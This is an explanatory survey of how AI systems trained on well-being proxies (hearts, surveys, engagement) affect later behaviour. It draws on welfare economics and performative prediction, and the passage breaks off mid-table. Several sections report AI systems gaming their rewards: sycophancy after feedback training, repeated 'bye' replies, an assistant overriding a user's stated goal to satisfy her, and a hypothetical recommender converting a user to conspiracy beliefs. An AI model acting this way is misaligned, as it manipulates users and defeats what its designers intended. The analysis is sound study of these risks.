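# Long-run incentive effects of AI systems that optimise measured well-being

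## Well-being scores as objectives, and how actions change later behaviour

Developers can train an AI system to raise a well-being measure, a number that stands for how well people are doing. It may be the share of a chatbot's answers that users mark with a heart, the average reply to a satisfaction survey, or the total earnings of everyone in an economic game. The measure is distinct from people's actual well-being, which developers cannot observe directly and which is hard to define. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that an instruction to "make us happy" could refer to momentary pleasure or general satisfaction with life, among other things.

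A system's actions can change how people behave, which alters the scores it later receives. Someone who gets help this month may plan on getting it next month. A viewer's tastes drift towards what the feed shows, and a customer who has filled in ten surveys may ignore the eleventh. Research on the problem comes partly from machine learning, chiefly work on chatbots and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or song), and partly from welfare economics, which studies how to allocate limited resources for the good of a whole society. The main concerns are that a system will ignore how its actions affect later behaviour, or will learn to use those effects to raise its own score.

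### From a score to a training objective

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to do more of whatever earned a high reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company applies this to ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it so that higher-rated responses become more likely.

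Training produces a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. A chatbot's policy determines how it replies to a given conversation. The policy of a system that distributes money determines how much each person gets after a given history of giving and taking.

The horizon is how far into the future the training objective counts outcomes. In the standard formulation, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take as their starting point, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that gives the largest value of

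$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the system takes there, $R$ is the reward for that step, $H$ is the horizon, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. If $H$ is 1, the sum has a single term and the system is myopic, meaning its training counts only the immediate outcome of each action.

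The choice of time horizon can reverse which action looks best. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models two kinds of content, "Chocolate", which is immediately engaging but reduces people's engagement over time, and "Kale", which does the opposite. Suppose, with invented figures, that one Chocolate item brings 10 minutes of viewing today and cuts viewing by 2 minutes on every later day, while a Kale item brings 6 minutes today and leaves later viewing unchanged. Chocolate yields 4 more minutes over one day, the two tie over three days, and Kale yields more over four days or longer. A myopic recommender serves Chocolate every time. Most industrial-style work was still myopic in 2023, optimising each recommendation on its own, according to *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023).

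### Three measures in use

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the chance that a reply will earn one. They then used that estimate as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They describe the heart as a proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. They justify the proxy partly by a correlation in which a ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of the user still being active in the second week. But returning is also only a sign of satisfaction, and people return to many things that do them little good. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data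 from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, among other changes, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

Video platforms can ask users directly whether they are satisfied. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" once they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. They can answer Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company feeds the answers into its ranking model as they arrive. The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. Kuaishou therefore gets answers for fewer than one view in ten thousand, and its model has to infer satisfaction for the rest.

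Facebook Reels similarly asks viewers, in a random share of sessions, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that a small model learns to predict these ratings, and videos with high predicted ratings get a modest boost in the ranking. Meta weights the responses to correct for who sees the survey and who declines to answer. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Because Meta had trained the model on the same survey, the result shows that the score moved as planned, but not that users were better off. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) had already criticised satisfaction surveys for relying on very few respondents and capturing only one moment of a longer experience.

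Many platforms infer user satisfaction from behaviour instead of asking about it. *UnifiedRL* (2024) describes the common measure as a weighted sum of watch time, clicks, likes, shares and other behaviour, within a single recommendation or a whole session. A system can therefore score well on "satisfaction" even if no user has said they were satisfied.

The economic case involves a planner, meaning a system or institution that allocates resources among people to raise a welfare total. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, built one for a repeated game in which players receive resources and can either give them back with interest or keep the proceeds. They first trained neural networks to play as humans do, then trained the planner in the resulting simulated economy to maximise the aggregate return to players. How players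 behave after receiving resources determines whether the common pool lasts.

Adding up payoffs involves a moral choice. Welfare economists score each possible outcome for a society using a rule called a social welfare function. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, use a version that averages people's utilities (how much each person benefits), each multiplied by a weight that the planner picks. Equal weights give the utilitarian version. Korinek and Balwit note that if each person's utility also rises linearly with what they consume, maximising welfare means maximising total consumption, whoever gets it. A planner that follows the philosopher John Rawls would consider only the worst-off person, and might allocate quite differently.

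### Routes from an action to a later score

An incentive effect is a change in people's later choices caused by what they expect the system to do. For example, a teenager who knows that a parent will drive him to school whenever he misses the bus stays in bed a little longer. Rosenfeld and Xu expect learning systems to encounter moral hazard, a well-known economic version of this effect in which users take excessive risks because the system bears the losses.

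Influence on the person is a change in someone's preferences, beliefs, skills or habits that the system causes. For example, a driver who has followed spoken directions for years may no longer be able to find her way across her own town. Because people also change for other reasons, identifying influence requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's judgments develop under the system with how they would have developed had the system done nothing. Influence need not be harmful, since a language tutor is meant to improve pupils' skills. Some simulators include influence on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), each simulated user has an interest score for every topic, from −1 (no interest) to 1 (full interest), and these scores shift with the documents the user consumes.

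Incentive effects depend on what people expect, so they can end as soon as expectations change. This gives a rough way to tell them from influence, which can take longer to undo. If a parent who has been giving a teenager lifts credibly says they will stop, the teenager can be at the bus stop the next morning. But a driver who has lost her sense of direction by relying on spoken directions won't recover it the day she switches them off.

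A report effect is a change in the measured score without a matching change in well-being. It can come from changes in the answers people give, how they use the scale, or who responds. For example, if a restaurant starts giving comment cards only to diners who look happy, its average rating will rise even if the food hasn't changed.

The routes can overlap. Rosenfeld and Xu describe users who overstate how much they value an accurate prediction because the system favours those with more to gain. These users respond to an incentive by changing what they report. The score alone is also not enough to determine why it changed. If a platform's average rating rises from 3.8 to 4.1, its users may be happier, they may have come to expect less, or the unhappy ones may have left.

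### Neglect and exploitation

A system neglects later behaviour when its training objective leaves that behaviour out. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. A misleading headline earns a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the reward in later periods. A recommender with a one-step horizon picks the clickbait every time because its objective excludes those later rewards, even though it gains nothing from the disillusionment itself.

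A system exploits later behaviour when it steers people towards states that score well. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing users' worries about health led to higher satisfaction than steady encouragement did, so the assistant ignores Alice's first request and supports her habit of eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied, and the assistant earns its reward by changing her. A longer horizon would include the clickbait reader's later disillusionment in the score, but it would not help Alice, because her assistant is already trained to maximise future satisfaction.

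*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Alice's assistant fits the definition if its designers meant it to help with the goals she came with. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a close parallel, an imagined traffic system that raises user satisfaction by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. They classify this as reward tampering, in which a system alters the objective itself, here people's preferences, and they count preventing such tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming.

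Exploitation is not always gaming. A planner that gives generously because recipients then pay more back is also steering people towards states that score well, which is what its designers want. The steering becomes gaming when it raises the score without producing the intended outcome.

Neglect is harder to classify. Read literally, the definition of gaming could cover it, because the myopic recommender satisfies its one-step objective without achieving what its designers intended. But Krakovna and colleagues also describe gaming as exploiting a loophole at the expense of the intended outcome, and neglect involves no loophole. The system's score would be just as high without the later harm. Neglect is better described as a badly chosen objective. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment as well as the reward, so the fault may lie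 with whoever set the horizon to one step, or with whoever built a simulator in which people never change.

Clickbait involves both gaming and neglect. It is gaming because the headline wins a click without delivering what a click is supposed to indicate, and neglect because readers lose trust afterwards.

Behind the gaming lies an idea that economists know as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. A measure usually tracks a goal for reasons that hold under ordinary conditions, and hard pressure on the measure can undo those reasons. The hearts on Meta AI's replies are a clear case. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant exchange. Han and colleagues compared three versions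 of the model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

At the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had only typed something unclear. The researchers saw no such repetition at a weight of 0.1. Hearts were a fair sign of a good conversation until training optimised strongly for them, and stronger optimisation did more damage.

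### What "learned" can mean

A fixed rule is a hand-written allocation or response rule that training does not change, such as "divide the pool equally". A frozen learned policy is trained and then left unchanged during use. It may still respond to the history it receives as input, so a frozen planner can give less today to a player who kept everything yesterday. A continually updated system is trained further on the behaviour of the people it serves.

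The word "learned" can describe both frozen policies and continually updated systems, which causes confusion when researchers compare "learned" systems with fixed rules. Kuaishou's ranking model is continually updated, since each new answer can alter it. A planner like the one Koster and colleagues trained in simulation is a frozen learned policy if it is then used with real people without further training. ChatGPT was between these two cases. OpenAI counted five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so users had a nearly stable policy for weeks or months and then a different one.

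People can form expectations about any of these, but with different confidence. Commitment means binding oneself to a rule in advance, so that people can rely on it when they choose. A hand-written rule is not a commitment if its owner may rewrite it next week. A frozen neural network can be one if the operator credibly promises to leave it in place and people can find out how it behaves. That promise is harder to give for a continually updated system, because the system will be trained on how people behave now, so a person who shows that she can manage on less may find that it has learned to give her less.

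## How dependable help changes what people do

People who can count on help when things go wrong may take less care to prevent it. Economists call the helper's problem the Samaritan's dilemma, after economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay of that name. Buchanan modelled it as a game between a helper and a recipient. In the version he called active, the helper prefers to help whether or not the recipient has made an effort. The recipient knows this and makes less effort. According to the economics publication ProMarket, Buchanan was writing about the harm that help can do to recipients, but also about inequality, individual responsibility and "strategic courage", roughly the willingness to refuse help now because of what people will do later if they can rely on it.

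### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that people can prepare for bad luck by saving or learning a second trade. Preparing lowers a person's well-being by 2. A prepared person has an 80% chance of ending at 10 and a 20% chance of ending in need, while an unprepared person always ends in need. Someone in need has a well-being of 4 without help and 9 with it, and each act of help lowers other people's total well-being by 4. The planner can't tell who prepared, and wants the highest average well-being after subtracting the losses from preparing and helping.

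If the planner never helps, a person who prepares can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 2 = 6.8, and a person who doesn't gets 4, so everyone prepares and the average total is 6.8.

Now the planner starts helping everyone in need. As long as people keep preparing, a fifth of them need help, and the average total rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 − 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.0. But a person who is certain of help can expect 7.8 from preparing and 9 from not preparing. People therefore stop preparing, everyone ends up in need, and the average total falls to 9 − 4 = 5.

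Between these extremes, suppose the planner helps with probability $q$, perhaps by lottery. Need is then worth $4 + 5q$ to the person in it, and preparing pays as long as

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2\,(4 + 5q) - 2 \;\ge\; 4 + 5q,$$

which simplifies to $q \le 0.7$. While people prepare, the average total is $6.8 + 0.2q$, so the planner should raise $q$ as far as 0.7, where the total is 6.94.

| Policy | Do people prepare? | Person's own expected result | Cost to others | Average total |
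|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | Yes | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Always help, before people adjust | Yes | 7.8 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Always help, after people adjust | No | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Help with probability 0.7 | Yes | 7.5 | 0.56 | 6.94 |

Each act of help looks right on its own. By the time someone is in need, it is too late to prepare, and helping raises that person's well-being by 5 while lowering that of others by 4, a net gain of 1. The gain is the same whether the person prepared and had bad luck or never tried to prepare. But well-being ends up 1.8 lower under a planner who always helps than under one who never does, because people already know that help is certain when they decide whether to prepare.

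The best rule is still generous. Even when everyone prepares, a fifth of people have bad luck, and helping each of them is a gain. Refusing them all would lose that gain without making anyone more careful, since everyone already prepares at any rate of help up to 0.7.

When the probability of help is exactly 0.7, people are indifferent between preparing and not preparing, and the example assumes that they prepare. A planner unsure of the threshold should aim a little low. Helping with probability 0.6 gives 6.92, a loss of only 0.02, while helping with probability 0.75 gives 4.75 because everyone stops preparing. The drop would be less sudden in practice because the cost of preparing differs between people. Someone whose cost is 1 instead of 2 keeps preparing until the probability of help passes 0.95, and someone whose cost is 0.8 or less keeps preparing even when help is certain.

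If the planner could see who had prepared, it could help only those people and reach 7.0. That rule works only if people believe the planner would turn away an unprepared person, even though helping them would also produce a net gain of 1.

The ranking also depends on whose well-being the measure counts. The people who may receive help do best when help is certain, at 9 compared with 7.5 under the 0.7 rule. A system scored only on their satisfaction would therefore always help, and it would score highest once everyone had stopped preparing. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* makes a related objection to Buchanan. In his game, once the helper is altruistic enough, the outcome he worried about is Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing, and so it is "not a dilemma at all". The objection has some force when one group always helps and another always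 receives. It has much less when the same people do both, because each ends up with 5 when they could have had 6.94.

### Judging acts and judging rules

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion in moral philosophy. Utilitarians disagree about whether to judge each act or general rules by their total benefit. *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* treats the two views as the same maximisation problem under different constraints. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given and picks the best act. A rule utilitarian picks one rule for all who follow the theory, assumes that everybody knows it, and takes into account what people would do with that knowledge.

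Harsanyi's main example is promise-keeping. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it would do slightly more good than keeping it. One broken promise reduces trust only a little, and an act utilitarian can count that harm. But if everyone knows that promises will be broken whenever that does more good, people will be much less willing to do useful work now for a reward later. No single breach causes this wider harm, so evaluating each breach separately leaves most of it out.

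Harsanyi distinguished a rule's effect on what people expect, and so on what they have reason to do, from the better-known problem of coordination. Suppose 1,000 voters favour a measure, 800 oppose it, and voting is a small nuisance. If the supporters are act utilitarians, each sees that one vote will almost certainly not matter and stays at home, so the measure fails. Rule utilitarians would all vote, and the measure would pass. Harsanyi thought coordination mattered less than the effects on expectations and incentives. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), he called these effects the basic difference between act and rule utilitarianism and complained that philosophers had almost completely neglected them.

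People do less when they can't rely on others to keep promises, and also when they can rely on others for help. Harsanyi's test covers both cases because it depends only on what people would do if they knew the rule. In the worked example, the test rules out guaranteed help, but it also rules out never helping, which yields 6.8 compared with 6.94.

The legal philosopher Donald Regan replied in *On Preferences and Promises* (1985) that act utilitarians can keep up a practice of promising. He imagines two friends, Damon and Pythias, who agree on Friday to have lunch on Monday. Damon wakes with a mild hangover, can't reach Pythias by telephone, and goes back to bed. Regan thinks most people would excuse him. Pythias could still sensibly rely on such a friend without being certain he would come, because going to the restaurant is worthwhile even if the chance of Damon turning up is only about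 50%.

Regan's point about odds seems right, and it applies to help too: people in the worked example stop preparing once the chance of help passes 70%, even though help isn't certain. But his defence of judging acts singly is harder to apply to help. Each friend wants to go to lunch if the other is going, so their expectations can support a good outcome, though Regan calls it a puzzle how such expectations start. A helper who judges each case on its own, however, will help whatever the other person has done. Anyone who understands this has no reason to prepare, so the only stable result is the one worth 5.

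### Forecasts based on the old policy

A planner can study how people behave, forecast what each policy would do, and still run into the problem. Suppose it has good records from the years when nobody received help, and they show that everyone prepares and a fifth of people end in need. A model fitted to those records would forecast a total of 7.0 under certain help, but the actual total would be 5.

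Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected to the large statistical models that governments then used to compare economic policies. Economists now call this objection the Lucas critique. The equations in such a model summarise decisions that people made under past policy. People choose what is best for them given what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. A change of policy will therefore systematically change the equations, and a forecast that holds them fixed will be wrong.

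His example of a tax credit shows how large the error can be. The credit cuts a firm's tax when it buys equipment. The standard method of the time treated any such credit as permanent, but governments often meant it to be temporary, so that firms would bring purchases forward. A firm that thinks the credit will disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now, and a firm that thinks it will stay has no reason to hurry. With a cost of capital $r$ of 0.14 a year and depreciation $\delta$ of 0.15, Lucas calculated the ratio between the effect of a credit that firms expect to be very short-lived and the effect of a permanent one as

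$$\frac{2 + r - \delta}{r + \delta} = \frac{1.99}{0.29} \approx 7.$$

For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, the ratio is about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to lower them somewhat. They are illustrations from a simple model, but even a much smaller ratio would matter to a government deciding how large a credit to offer.

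Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts and expected them to improve, but he argued that forecasting well under the present policy is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a different one. The same applies to a planner trained in a simulation. If the simulated people behave as real people did under the old policy and never react to the new one, the simulation can match past data closely and still lead the planner to recommend guaranteed help.

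Lucas preferred that governments announce policy rules, because there is some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a rule they understand. When a government instead changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the pattern slowly and unevenly, and nobody can predict their response. He also said that no theoretical argument ruled out the possibility that a person or group free to decide case by case would do better.

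### Rules versus discretion

A year later, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a stronger claim in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The official background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics presents their work as a decisive step towards the new framework that Lucas's critique had called for. They assume a policymaker who has a goal that everyone accepts and who fully understands how its actions work. They show that if the policymaker chooses the best action at each moment, it will usually achieve the goal less well than it could have. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this result holds even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on a clash of interests.

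"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to build. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams there, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best option will be to protect them. So they build, and the government builds the dams.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every point, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. In a version with two periods, people make a choice $x_1$ before the government sets its later policy $\pi_2$, and a second choice $x_2$ afterwards. The government wants to maximise a social objective $S$. The condition for the best plan contains a term that the condition for the consistent policy lacks:

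$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are the functions that describe how people choose. The factor in front is how much people's early choice changes with the later policy they expect. The bracket is the effect of that early choice on the social objective, both directly and through what people do next. If either is zero, the consistent policy is also the best one. In the worked example neither is zero, because the expected chance of help determines whether people prepare, and preparing greatly changes the total.

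In that example, the consistent policy is always to help. A planner may announce that it will help seven people in ten, but when it meets one of the other three, helping still produces a net gain of 1. If nothing binds the planner to its announcement, it will help, and people who foresee this won't prepare, so the total stays at 5.

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account but ignores how people's expectations of its present decision affected their earlier choices. They explicitly deny that the resulting failure is "due to myopia". Much of the discussion of AI systems concerns objectives with short horizons, but lengthening the horizon only makes a system consider later outcomes, not its effect on those earlier choices.

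An exception arises if people form expectations mechanically from past events. Refusing help today then makes people more careful tomorrow, and a far-sighted planner can take that benefit into account. Kydland and Prescott accept that ordinary planning methods would work in this case, but they doubt that people are so mechanical, because a change of government can alter expectations before the new government has done anything. People probably both learn from past events and reason about how the planner makes decisions, so a longer planning horizon should help more where they rely mainly on past events.

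Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that repeatedly measures how firms invest, sets the tax credit that looks best on those measurements, and measures again after firms have adjusted. AI developers repeat a similar cycle when they retrain a system on its users' behaviour. In most of the simulations the process settled, but always on a policy that was worse than some other simple rule. In one case, results improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, and the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. Short trials can therefore mislead, since an evaluator who stopped after two rounds would have reported success. In another case, the process never settled and the economy swung more widely with each round. The economy was a model whose parameters Kydland and Prescott chose, and they called such structures "far from a tested theory".

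Their remedy was to compare whole rules in advance, choose one that works well, and make it hard to abandon. They preferred simple rules, because everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and suggested that changes might take effect only after two years. Such a rule can be generous rather than harsh. Patents, another of their examples, commit society to letting inventors keep exclusive rights. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

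### How strongly people respond

The worked example assumes that everyone stops preparing as soon as stopping would make them better off. If instead only a share $s$ of people stop when help is certain, and the rest carry on out of habit, the average total under certain help is $7 - 2s$. Certain help then beats never helping if fewer than 10% of people stop, and it beats the 0.7 rule if fewer than 3% do. Whether dependable help does harm therefore depends partly on how many people actually stop preparing, which the theory alone can't determine.

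The best evidence on how people respond to dependable money comes from experiments with cash. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report one of the largest in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in two US states to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The share of recipients in the labour market fell by 2.0 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week. Their income excluding the payments fell by about $1,500 a year, or about $2,000 in a revised version of the paper. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so their other income fell by roughly 13 to 18 cents for each extra dollar.

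Recipients did respond, but most kept working. They spent the time they gained mainly on leisure, according to OpenResearch, which ran the trial. A planner that measured well-being by earnings would count this as a pure loss, although the recipients presumably valued the time. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients' reported well-being was higher than the comparison group's in the first year of the three-year trial and no different after that, so a survey taken only in the first year would have overstated the benefit.

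Smaller trials suggest a weaker effect on work or none. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, reviews 30 randomised US pilots that published employment results. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. Only four of the 30 pilots paid at least 500 people, so many of the individual estimates must be imprecise. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, also found the combined evidence consistent with "no appreciable work disincentive". The large trial deserves more weight than any single small one, but together the trials suggest that payments reduce work modestly or not at all.

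None of this tests the worked example directly. In the trial by Vivalt and colleagues, people kept the money whether or not they worked. In the example, people get help only if they are in need, so a person who prepares successfully gives up the chance of receiving it. That is a stronger reason to change behaviour than having more money. Help that depends on need could therefore have a larger effect than these trials found, though they don't show how much larger.

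### When refusing help does the damage

The example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that someone who goes through a bad period without help can prepare as well afterwards as before. A driver who can't pay for a repair may lose the job that would have paid for the next one. Someone who has sold her tools to cover the rent can't go back to her trade, even if she has strong reasons to.

The ranking changes if the choice in the example is repeated and anyone left at 4 is too poor to prepare in the next round. If the planner never helps, a fifth of the people who can still prepare fall into need each round and never recover. After ten rounds nearly nine in ten are trapped, and the average total is falling towards 4. Certain help still yields 5, so never helping goes from second best to worst. Helping with probability 0.7 does best, at about 6.76, because most people who fall into the trap get help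 in the following round and recover. Allocation games can contain a similar trap, because a player who receives nothing cannot give anything back.

In the original example, a planner that refuses help gives people a reason to be careful. In the new version, refusal also leaves some people unable to act on that reason, so it influences the people themselves as well as their incentives. A planner that saw only low effort among the people it had refused might wrongly conclude that they needed a stronger incentive rather than money.

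The cash trials offer limited support for this argument. Landry reports that payments reduced hardship and helped people cope with the unstable incomes of low-wage work. A small average rise in employment could mean that money allowed some people to take jobs that had been out of reach, but other explanations also fit. The large trial offers less support. If lack of cash had been holding many recipients back, three years of payments should have let them train or find better work. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on qualifications and no improvement in job quality, though younger recipients may have pursued more education.

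Those results come from a group in which many people were coping. Pathways to Work, a US government clearinghouse for employment research, records that 58% of the participants had jobs. A trap like the one in the example would affect people who had just fallen into crisis, and an average over everyone on a low income could easily miss it. A better test would give help at random to some people in a sudden crisis, then follow those who did and didn't receive it long enough to see who could still work, save or train.

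## When training takes account of a system's effect on people

A planner in the helping example can reach the best total, 6.94, only if something in its training connects how often it helps with how many people prepare. A long horizon doesn't guarantee this, because a planner trained in a simulator where everyone always prepares will learn to help every time, however many rounds its objective counts. A myopic planner that learns from real people has data on how they respond, but its objective counts only the immediate result of each act of help, which is always a gain of 1.

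When the training data include people's responses to a system, the system's planning horizon can determine whether it acts on them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns Bob into a believer, and the system earns 100 points each time after that. For any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time.

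Developers can also accidentally select for long-run effects on users when they choose between systems. A company might train ten chatbots, each to get the best rating for its next reply, and then keep the one whose users are most active a month later. That choice favours a chatbot that changes its users' habits, even though none of the chatbots was rewarded for this in training.

### When deployment changes the data

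Machine learning usually assumes that a model doesn't affect the data it will be used on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, so that drivers switch to it and fill it up. A video recommendation can instead be self-fulfilling, since people are more likely to watch what a platform displays prominently.

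Let $\theta$ be the model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that people generate once it is in use. $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the model's average loss, or error, on data $\mathcal{D}$. The performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A model can then be "best" in two senses. A stable point $\theta_S$ is best for the data it produces, while an optimum $\theta_O$ has the lowest risk once the data have responded:

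$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta} \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)), \qquad \theta_O \in \arg\min_{\theta} \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and looking for another model that would do better on those data. Checking whether the model is optimal requires knowing what data each alternative would produce, which the developer generally can't learn from data collected under the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because nothing the developer observes contradicts the model, though a better one may exist.

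Many developers deal with changing data by retraining on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't shift too much when the model changes. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$, which must be below 1. $\varepsilon$ is how far the data move when the model changes, $\beta$ is how strongly the training signal responds to the data, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance.

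Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which the stable point has nearly the lowest possible loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can otherwise have a performative risk far above the minimum, and propose minimising that risk directly.

### Why retraining ends in certain help

In the helping example, the policy is the probability of help, $q$, and the aim is a high total instead of a low loss. Suppose a planner records what people do under its current policy, finds the policy that would give the highest total if that behaviour stayed the same, and switches to it.

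| Policy in use | What people do | Actual total | Best policy on these data | Forecast for that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | Everyone prepares | 6.8 | Always help | 7.0 |
| Help with probability 0.7 | Everyone prepares | 6.94 | Always help | 7.0 |
| Always help | Nobody prepares | 5 | Always help | 5 |

Always helping is the only stable policy, and retraining reaches it in one round from any starting point. Helping with probability 0.7 is optimal but unstable, because a planner that treats people's preparation as fixed expects more help to do better. Once the planner always helps, nobody prepares, and its data seem to confirm the choice. From those data, it forecasts that helping with probability 0.7 would yield 4.7 and never helping would yield 4. Both forecasts are far too low, because people would start preparing again under either policy.

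By contrast, the planner's forecast for its own policy is exactly right. A *performative* forecast, one that influences the outcome it predicts, can be both accurate and harmful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows the stronger result that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration on the outcomes its own use brings about and still have the highest possible performative risk.

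Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of replacing a model $\phi$ with a model $\theta$ into learning and steering:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

The first term is how well the new model does on today's data, and improving it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the effect of steering people towards different behaviour. If the planner cuts the chance of help from 100% to 70%, the total first falls from 5 to 4.7, then rises by 2.24 as people start preparing. A planner that considers only the first term will never make this cut. Including the bracketed term gives the planner a reason to make it, but also a reason to shape people's behaviour in any other way that raises the total, including ways its designers would reject.

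The stable policy here is what Kydland and Prescott called the consistent policy, and the optimum is the policy they wanted governments to commit to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner likewise compare the optimum to the outcome of a game in which the decision-maker moves first and the population responds.

The basic framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. This assumption fits incentive effects reasonably well, because people can respond to the current rule. It is a poor fit for lasting influence, where the data depend on past policies as well as the present one, as happens if people who go without help become too poor to prepare. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describes extensions in which people respond to the whole history of deployed models or adjust gradually.

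### A test of myopic training

A developer who doesn't want a system to steer people might train it myopically and assume that it will ignore its effect on their later behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran the first direct experimental tests of that assumption. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system causes in its own input data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the system doesn't act on it.

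They built what they call unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on one piece of code at a time. In the main one, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
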